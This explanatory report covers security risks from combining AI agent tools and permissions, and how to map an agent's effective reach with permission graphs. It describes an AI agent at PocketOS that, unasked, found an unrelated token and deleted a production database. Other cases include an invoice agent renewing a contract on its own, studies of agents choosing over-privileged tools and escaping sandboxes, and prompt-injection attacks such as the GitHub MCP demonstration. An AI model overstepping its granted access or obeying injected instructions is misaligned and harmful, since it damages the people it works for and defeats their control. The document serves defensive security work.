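Reading private files and sending email are ordinary permissions, and many employees have both. An agent with both can email a private file to anyone. Correcting folder permissions and group memberships doesn't remove this risk, because the agent may be properly authorized to do both.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security checks. An agent with both tools can read an internal document and post its contents to an outside server. People who approve the tools separately can miss this risk because the file reader can't send anything and the web client can't open files.

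### Why approving one tool at a time misses combinations

The number of possible tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Adding an eleventh takes one approval but creates 10 new pairs and 45 new groups of three, which nobody is likely to review.

A second tool can also defeat a safeguard built into the first. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another that writes files. An attacker can have the agent write a blocked command into a script and then run the script. The first tool allows this because it checks only the text of the command it receives.

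Zha and colleagues used automated analysis to look for such flaws in 10,121 MCP servers. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) depended on a chain of tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, but the researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 chains in a sample they tested. The last tool did not cause the harm by itself in any of the 19. The analysis covered only tools on the same server, so it would miss a combination such as a drive connector and an email connector from different makers.

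*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports a much higher share. Its testing software found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, and about 83% of those vulnerabilities required more than one tool. The software was designed to find multi-tool vulnerabilities, so their share of all vulnerabilities is probably lower.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else manipulates into misusing its legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

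Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

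Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reason to write there. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Adding a connector can likewise make a reasonably safe agent unsafe.

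Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. Since customers would have no capability for the billing file, they couldn't direct the compiler to it.

An agent such as the renewals assistant is harder to fix because it receives its instructions and the customer's contract as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and advises companies to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

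He also recommends giving a model only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion. This strict rule would stop the renewals assistant from posting in the sales team's channel while it processes a customer's contract, because the customer can't post there.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

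- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to read the private data and send it to the attacker through the outside communication. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors can't do this for people who combine these capabilities themselves, which the Model Context Protocol makes easy.

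*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an attack, first reported by Snyk Labs, that needed two MCP servers. One fetched web pages and the other converted files to a simpler text format. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to read a local file through the second server and send its contents out through the first.

Few tools alone give an attacker everything needed to expose private data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed that 1,062 of them (8.7%) had at least one of the three capabilities an attacker must combine to do this. Only two tools had all three. A company that reviewed its tools one by one would therefore find very few that were dangerous on their own.

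It can also be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate with the outside. In May 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the email program requested the images, and the request could carry stolen data to the attacker. The renewals assistant's chat channel might have the same weakness, even with only employees in it, if the chat tool loads images from the web.

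Untrusted content can be equally hard to recognise. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers put instructions into a web form for potential customers. The form's contents were saved in a customer record, and the agent followed the instructions when an employee asked about that record. The renewals assistant also reads customer records, so stopping it from reading contracts would not necessarily protect it from text written by outsiders.

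### The GitHub demonstration

The GitHub attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite was a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, which describes it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, so the researchers opened one that contained hidden instructions. They then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.

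The agent read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The attack required three permissions at the same time:

| Permission | What it did in the attack | What happens without it |
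|---|---|---|
| Read issues in the public repository | Brought the attacker's text to the agent | The agent never sees the instructions |
| Read the private repositories | Supplied the private material | The agent has no private code or notes to publish |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Published the material | The material doesn't reach the public repository |

A software developer could reasonably want an agent to have any of these permissions. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the code of GitHub's MCP server and argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone by patching the server. The agent's software asked users to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

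GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This guards against the theft of valuable credentials, but it probably would not have stopped the demonstration, because a scan for credentials would not detect a salary.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

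- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context, so nothing it read before can influence it. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it should not act on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the company should have another reliable way to check them.

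The main difference from the trifecta is the addition of "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a record or making a payment. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because his trifecta covers only data theft.

The renewals assistant reads text written by customers and can look up private customer records. If its channel contains only employees and doesn't load outside images, it has no obvious way to send data out, so the trifecta is incomplete. However, because it has write access it doesn't need, an instruction hidden in a contract could make it lower the price in that customer's record. This combination of permissions breaks the Rule of Two, even though no data leaves the company.

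Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, while Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if it is supervised. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse a combination of permissions while trying to do what its user asked. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has to prepare a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, finds industry figures on the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. It has permission for every step, and nobody has attacked it or told it to disclose salaries, but the email sends out salary data that should have stayed inside the company.

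OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and has permission to pay vendors. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would interrupt its work, so it tries to renew the subscription. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price may be within the agent's limit, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make.

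The payment system can check the vendor and the amount, but it can't distinguish paying an old bill from taking on a new obligation. OpenAI expects an employee to recognise the difference and ask a manager, and conventional software to stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent might instead conclude that renewing the subscription helps it process invoices. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

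Both examples are hypothetical, but they show a limit of defences against prompt injection. An agent that ignored every hidden instruction could still email the salaries or renew the subscription.

### When one agent acts on what another writes

Two agents can together have a risky combination of permissions even if neither has it alone. Suppose the hypothetical company adds an outreach agent, which reads text only from the internal renewals channel and emails customers whose contracts are about to expire. The renewals assistant can read private records and text written by customers, but it can't send email.

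A customer hides an instruction in a contract, asking for the reminder to include other customers' discounts. The renewals assistant looks up the discounts and posts them. The outreach agent treats the post as background and includes the discounts in its email to the customer. The two agents share no credentials, and the people who approved them may never have met. A queue of support tickets or a shared document could also connect them.

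The renewals assistant can't send email itself, so the permission to do so isn't part of its effective reach. But it can influence how the outreach agent uses that permission, so a company that wants to measure the possible harm also needs a formal model of that influence.

This can also happen without an attacker. If the renewals assistant misreads a date, the outreach agent may tell a customer that a contract is ending when it has another year to run. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK* that faulty results can spread from agent to agent this way, just as hostile ones can.

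Tracking where the text came from is difficult. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that would enforce a ceiling on combinations. In that system, an agent's helpers inherit a record of what the agent has been exposed to, but the record doesn't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent. So the outreach agent would see a message from a colleague's assistant, with no sign that a customer had written part of it.

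### Does every useful agent hold a risky combination?

An email assistant handles private information and text written by strangers, and it is of little use if it can't send messages. Many other agents that companies want need the same kinds of access, so a rule against risky combinations might seem to forbid most useful work.

Schneider and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They wrote 16 security policies for 32 common tools and tested which policies could apply together. Their strict rule let an agent combine only tools cleared for the same level of sensitive data, which blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser rule allowed different levels to mix but kept non-public data away from tools that send things out. It blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy under both rules. The researchers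 stress that the percentages depend on their particular set of tools and policies, so another company's could be much lower.

The objection is weaker if the limits apply to each session instead of to everything the agent may ever do. Invariant Labs suggests limiting a coding agent to one repository per session. The agent could still work on all of its user's repositories over a day, but text from a public repository could not lead it to open a private one. Meta also describes an agent that researches something on the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

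This works only if the new session keeps nothing from earlier ones. If the agent saves notes in one session and reads them in the next, an attacker's instruction can pass through the notes, much as it passed through the renewals channel.

A company can also let the agent read what it needs but limit the final action. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients, or that has a person check each message before it is sent. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop hidden instructions from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Willison thinks outside communication is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making the agent much less useful.

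Jiang and colleagues tested a more selective limit on the final action. Their software records where each piece of data may go, and anything the agent makes from several pieces may go only where every one of those pieces may go. If salaries may only appear on the user's screen, the agent can't email a summary that contains them, even if the rest of the summary came from public websites. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without the software and at most 4.8% of the time with it, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. Agents can therefore remain useful under such a limit, at least when somebody describes the tools and data carefully. In a separate test with careless descriptions, the software blocked only 27.3% of attacks.

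Human approval is a less reliable limit. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all its requests. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, each of 1,053 paid developers saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session, and only 13.6% refused it. The agent's "auto mode", which decides without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

Better models may also make the combinations less dangerous. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its newer models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He has reason to be careful, since a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them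 more than 90% of the time. The new result is still a large improvement on the GitHub demonstration, but it doesn't cover cases like the invoice agent, which involved no attacker.

The renewals assistant needs only a very narrow final action. The company could let it choose a contract and have ordinary software post the customer's name and the expiry date in the one permitted channel. A hidden instruction might still make the assistant choose the wrong contract, but the assistant could not write a message giving other customers' discounts to the outreach agent.

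## How an agent gains access while it works

The renewals assistant can gain more access after the company sets it up, even if nobody changes a group, a folder or a token. It might find a password in a file it is reading, or the maker of one of its connectors might add new tools. It might also make a permitted request and get back an account or key that opens more than the task requires. An inventory of its permissions taken at deployment would not include any of this added access.

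### A token in an unrelated file

A coding agent that can read a developer's disk can already do whatever the keys stored there allow, so a map of the agent's access has to include each key as a link. The developer may have forgotten the keys are there.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane says the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing.

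The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it covered his whole Railway account, including the volume, which held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

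The deletion also removed the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers turned up to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say whether the recovered data came from the off-site backups.

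Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. The delay makes a mistake much less damaging, but it doesn't reduce what a token can do. An agent with the same token could still delete a volume, and someone would have to notice within 48 hours to undo it.

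### What each side blamed

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and he says PocketOS's project rules also contained safety instructions. The agent deleted the volume anyway. He concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits. He criticized Railway for not asking for confirmation, keeping backups with the original data, and giving no warning of how much the token could do. He left the model's own responsibility for another post.

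Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is correct. The request itself and the token's scope are much better evidence, and both companies agree on those.

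Abdelwahab accepts some of the blame on Railway's behalf. He says the token had the maximum possible access, and that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says the agent called an old part of the API directly, which bypassed safeguards Railway had already built. In his view, agents work from an interpretation of a task, which can drift, and they often don't understand the difference between staging and production. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

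The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively has full control. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, and Railway's documentation describes what each is for:

| Level | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all the user's workspaces | Personal scripts and local development |
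| Workspace token | One workspace | Automation that a team shares |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments and automation for one service |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user picks when giving consent | Outside applications acting for the user |

Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but Crane still has a point. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but neither company describes a way to limit a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even a project token created to manage them might have been able to delete the production volume. Railway's documentation also suggests using account tokens for local development, where a coding agent is likely to find them.

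### How often agents use more power than they need

One incident can't show whether PocketOS was unlucky. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured a related tendency in 11 models to pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

Researchers wrote 544 scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks. A more powerful tool bypasses those checks by writing directly to the database.

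Each of the six tools could complete the task, so an agent that chose a powerful one didn't need it. Two models checked that every tool was sufficient in each scenario, then human reviewers discarded any scenario in which a weaker tool couldn't do the task or the difference in privilege was unclear.

The agent had up to five turns. To see how it handled setbacks, the researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Let *R* be the set of adequate tools the agent has not yet tried, and *p*(*t*) the privilege of tool *t*. Choosing tool *h* counts as over-privileged if

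*p*(*t*) < *p*(*h*) for at least one tool *t* in *R*

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

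In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They also counted how often an agent used a powerful tool at any point. The original measure doesn't count an agent that tries each weaker tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying a weaker tool would have worked.

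| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, Parkinson and colleagues | Any use of a powerful tool, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
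| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The original measure makes some models look far more careful than they are. Kimi K2.5's rate on it is 18.0%, but the model used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The large gap for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret because, in the rerun, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. We can therefore learn little from its result about how it would choose after a failure.

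The rerun also supports the idea that errors are the main trigger, at least for two of the small models. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. When tools returned errors, their rates of over-privileged choice were 56.6% and 63.4%. The PocketOS agent likewise turned to the token after hitting an obstacle.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's caution meant that it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem. Crane would surely have preferred that to what happened, but a company might not keep an agent that gives up whenever a service is briefly down.

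Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing tools with more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested one such method on two small models. It cut the harmfulness score of one, Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choice rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. It makes sense that refusal training didn't help, because a request such as updating an employee's manager is acceptable. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choice to 27%. Showing a model each tool's privilege level also helped in the rerun.

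These tests used simulated tools, and an agent at work won't usually have three powerful tools and three weaker ones that all do the same job. The models tested are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would do this in a real company, but they suggest that PocketOS's agent was not an isolated case.

In these tests the agent was allowed to use every tool, but Anthropic has tested something closer to the PocketOS case, in which a model goes outside the access it was given. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests the company's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine it. The model may still escape sometimes, so a company would still need to keep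 stray credentials out of its reach.

### Tools that arrive after approval

A connector can also give an agent new abilities. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software gets a list of tools from each server, and the server's developers can change that list at any time. If they add tools that work with the scopes the agent's token already has, nobody sees another consent screen.

Suppose the renewals assistant uses a customer records connector that starts with two tools, one to look up a record and one to edit it. A year later, the software maker adds a third tool that merges duplicate records in bulk. The assistant's token already includes the "write customer records" scope, so the new tool works at once. When the head of sales operations approved that scope, the assistant could only damage records one at a time.

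A new tool that needs a new scope should trigger a new consent request. This safeguard can fail if the server signs in to the service behind it with its own, broader credential. A company can keep a connector at a fixed version if it runs the connector on its own computers, but it can't do this with one that the software maker hosts.

A new tool can also change how the agent uses its old ones. Parkinson and colleagues cite research showing that small edits to tools' names and descriptions affect which tool a model picks. An assistant that used to edit one record at a time might start using the bulk tool because the tool's description seems like a better match.

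Good figures on how often approved connectors gain tools are hard to find. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) mentions one proposed safeguard, which ties a tool's description to a cryptographic identity so that software can detect later changes. The paper focuses more on a case this safeguard would miss, in which the tool stays the same but a call to it creates a new account or key.

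### When a permitted request returns too much

Zhu and Wang imagine a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The agent orders it, and every check on the purchase passes. The price is within the limit, the agent's token covers the request, and the provider delivers. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can connect to the outside world, so the agent now has far more authority than the task allows.

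They call this the "post-fulfillment activation gap". A check that looks only at the transaction can't close it, because it can't distinguish a harmless computer from a dangerous one when both could come with the same request, price and receipt.

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from acquiring free resources. In one example, a task permits one active helper, but an agent signs up for four free ones under four names. Refunds can also defeat a spending limit. An agent that returns a purchase gets its budget back, but the credential that came with the purchase may still work. If it does, the agent can buy a second credential and hold both.

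Cloud providers already deal with part of this. Amazon Web Services treats permission to start a server separately from permission to give that server a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want a check that works across providers and also covers accounts, keys and other agents. It has six steps. Suppose the renewals assistant may ask the shared drive to create a temporary search index of the contracts folder, which comes with its own key:

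1. Propose: the control system checks that the task allows the assistant to request an index.
2. Reserve: it sets aside any money or quota that the request will use.
3. Dispatch: it sends the request to the drive.
4. Quarantine: the drive returns a key, which the system locks away where the assistant can't use it.
5. Resolve: the system finds out from the drive what the key really opens, without relying on what the assistant asked for.
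6. Activate: the system decides whether the assistant may use the key, given everything else it can already use.

If the key gives access to the whole drive, the system refuses to approve it at the last step. If the system can't determine what the key gives access to, it must either assume the broadest access possible or withhold the key. When the system approves a key, the assistant gets only a reference to it and must go through the system for every use. The system checks again each time, since the key or the rules may have changed.

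In the last step, the system checks the new resource both on its own and in combination with the access the agent already has. It activates the resource only if the whole set is acceptable. For example, a company could allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish on the web, but not both. A new grant doesn't reset the limits, because the system counts grants from the same issuer to the same controlling identity together as long as the policy stays the same.

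Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 invented cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which used only details such as the amount or the OAuth scope, accepted all 60 because the researchers had built every case to pass them. The result illustrates how simpler checks can miss unsafe purchases, but it doesn't show how often that happens with real ones.

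The researchers also connected parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tool, to software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases ran, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. However, no language model chose the actions, and the tests involved no outside provider. The researchers also chose the kinds of unsafe case in advance, whereas an attacker would look for others.

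The checks took a median of about two milliseconds for a whole case, not counting the time to contact a provider or save anything to disk. Getting the necessary information could be a bigger obstacle. Zhu and Wang looked for the 39 facts their system needs in 32 published specifications and other public sources. None had them all, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries they checked were unavailable. A company would have to get most of the facts from each provider or work them out itself.

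Their mathematical guarantees also hold only if every new resource, and every use of it, goes through the control system. The versions they tested exclude agents that run general commands or connect directly to the network, as coding agents often do. The PocketOS agent used an existing token to send its request straight to Railway, so there was no new resource to quarantine.

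## Using a permission graph to compute what an agent can reach

The control system that Zhu and Wang propose compares each new resource with the access an agent already has, so someone must first find out what that access is. The drive can show who may open a folder, and the company's directory can show who belongs to a group, but neither records the passwords people have left in documents. A permission graph combines the folder permissions, group memberships and passwords into one map. A short program can then start at the agent and find everything the agent can reach.

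### Nodes and links

The graph's nodes are agents, users, groups, credentials and resources such as folders, record types, channels and databases. A service account or an agent's own identity counts as a user. Each link points from whoever has access towards what that access gives them.

| Link | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as | An agent | A user | The renewals assistant acts as a salesperson |
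| Member of | A user or group | A group | Sales is a member of All Staff |
| May read, write, post or delete | A user, group or credential | A resource | Sales may read the contracts folder |
| Contains a credential | A resource | A credential | A folder contains a database token |
| May create | An agent, user or credential | An account, key or agent | An administrator may create an account |

The direction of access is easy to get wrong when one group is a member of another. If Sales is a member of All Staff, people in Sales can open whatever All Staff can open, but the rest of the staff can't open Sales's folders.

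Each "may read", "may write", "may post" or "may delete" link represents one permission. A permission that the agent can reach by two routes counts once. For delegated access, the graph should include only what the token's scopes and the user's permissions both allow.

### The algorithm

1. Put the agent on a list.
2. Pick a node on the list that the program hasn't examined yet, and follow every link that leaves it.
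3. Add the nodes at the other end, unless they are already on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has examined every node on the list.

The same thing in symbols, going one round at a time, starts with *R*₀ = {agent} and then computes

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {every node that a link from *R*ₖ leads to}

until a round adds nothing. The agent's effective reach is every permission on the links that leave the final set. Groups that contain each other don't trap the program, because it never examines the same node twice.

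The program looks at each node and link at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to their combined number. Links usually add more to the running time than nodes do. *ResidualAuth* (2026) counts the ways that authority can pass between *N* people or agents below a single root, and finds *N*² possible links for each right. With 1,000 people or agents, that is a million links per right, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. The program can also start from a database and follow the links backwards to find every agent and person who can reach it.

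### Links that need two conditions

Some access requires two conditions to be met at once. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on company networks, an attacker needs two permissions, GetChanges and GetChangesAll, to copy password data. BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, draws permission graphs to find routes an attacker could take. Before searching for routes, it looks for this pair of permissions and replaces them with a single link that the search can follow, as SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains. SpecterOps' *GH_CanWriteBranch* describes a similar step for GitHub, where the software checks both the rule on reviewing changes and the rule on who may push them before it draws a link to a protected branch.

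The agent may find what a link requires at different points in the search, such as a password in a folder and a second login code in a mailbox, so the program can't always combine links beforehand. It can instead keep a counter for each combined link, starting at the number of conditions. The program lowers the counter by one each time the agent meets a condition and follows the link when the counter reaches zero. This adds little computation, since the program still handles each condition only once. Zhu and Wang use links of this kind, which join several inputs to one output, to represent the resources an agent acquires.

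An agent that can post in a channel but not read it can't see a password that a colleague posted there last year, so the program should follow a "contains a credential" link only if the agent can read the resource.

A "may create" link could keep the program running forever, because an agent might create a helper that creates another helper, and so on. To prevent this, one node can represent all helpers of the same kind, with the broadest permissions any of them could have. The program will then finish, though it may overstate the agent's reach.

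### The renewals assistant has 39 permissions

Suppose the renewals assistant acts as a salesperson who can read two folders that colleagues shared with her directly. She is in the Sales group, which can read five others, including the contracts folder. Sales belongs to All Staff, which can read another 12. The assistant can also read and write four types of customer record and post in ten chat channels. One of the All Staff folders contains a token that grants permission to read and delete the production database.

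| Round | What the program adds | Permissions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The salesperson | 0 |
| 2 | The Sales group, 2 folders, 4 record types (read and write) and 10 channels | 20 |
| 3 | The All Staff group and 5 folders | 25 |
| 4 | 12 folders | 37 |
| 5 | The token | 37 |
| 6 | Reading and deleting the database | 39 |
| 7 | Nothing | 39 |

The assistant needs three of these 39 permissions, so the other 36 are excess. Looking up the salesperson in the database's settings would not reveal the last two, because the database recognises only the token.

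Strictly, the assistant can use the database permissions only if it has both the token and a tool that can send it to the database. Its three connectors don't include such a tool. Counting the permissions anyway is safer, because the token would become usable as soon as somebody let the assistant run code on the company's network.

### Comparing repairs

To see what a repair would achieve, the company can delete the relevant links from the graph and run the program again.

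| Repair | Permissions left | Database still within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | Yes |
| Stop sharing the folder that holds the token | 36 | No |
| Make customer records read-only | 35 | Yes |
| Remove Sales from All Staff | 25 | No |
| Give the assistant its own identity with three grants | 3 | No |

Making customer records read-only removes four permissions, while unsharing the folder removes three. But most companies would surely rather have an assistant that can edit customer records than one that can delete the production database. The count gives both permissions equal weight, so permissions need to be weighted by severity before the count can be used to rank repairs.

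Unsharing the folder also leaves the token working for anyone who has already copied it. If the company instead revokes the token and leaves the folder shared, the assistant has 37 permissions, one more than with the folder unshared, but nobody can use the token. Doing both is better still.

A repair can also fail because a second route exists. If another All Staff folder holds a copy of the token, unsharing the first folder leaves 38 permissions, and the agent can still reach the database. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that preserves second routes on purpose. When somebody withdraws one grant, access to a shared agent continues as long as another independent path remains valid. That makes sense if two managers have each authorised the same agent, but it means that removing one link is little evidence that access has ended until the program has run again.

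Removing Sales from All Staff would reduce the assistant's access, but it would also take 12 folders away from every salesperson. If those include the expense forms, somebody will probably put the group back. Giving the assistant a separate identity leaves employees' access unchanged. It is also the only one of these fixes that limits the assistant to three permissions, provided the drive, the records system and the chat tool all allow such narrow grants. The salesperson and any other agent that acts for her could still read the token, so the company would also need to revoke the token.

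### When no algorithm can give the answer

The program finds what an agent can reach through the links that exist now. An agent that can share folders or add people to groups could also change those links, and Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara includes such changes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this broader question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

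The model represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that object, such as "read" or "own". A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys users, programs or objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else permission to read it. A right leaks if a command can add it to a cell that didn't already contain it.

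Leaks in this sense are often harmless, as when someone shares a file with a colleague. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing from the table anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The question is then whether any sequence of commands could leak a particular right.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape for memory. Each square of the tape is represented by a user who owns the user representing the next square. Rights represent the symbol on each square and the machine's current state. Commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. One chosen right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can determine for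 every system whether a right will leak.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". An algorithm may still exist for a particular system. If commands can't create anything, the question is decidable for every system, though the answer may take impractically long to compute. It is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems aren't very realistic.

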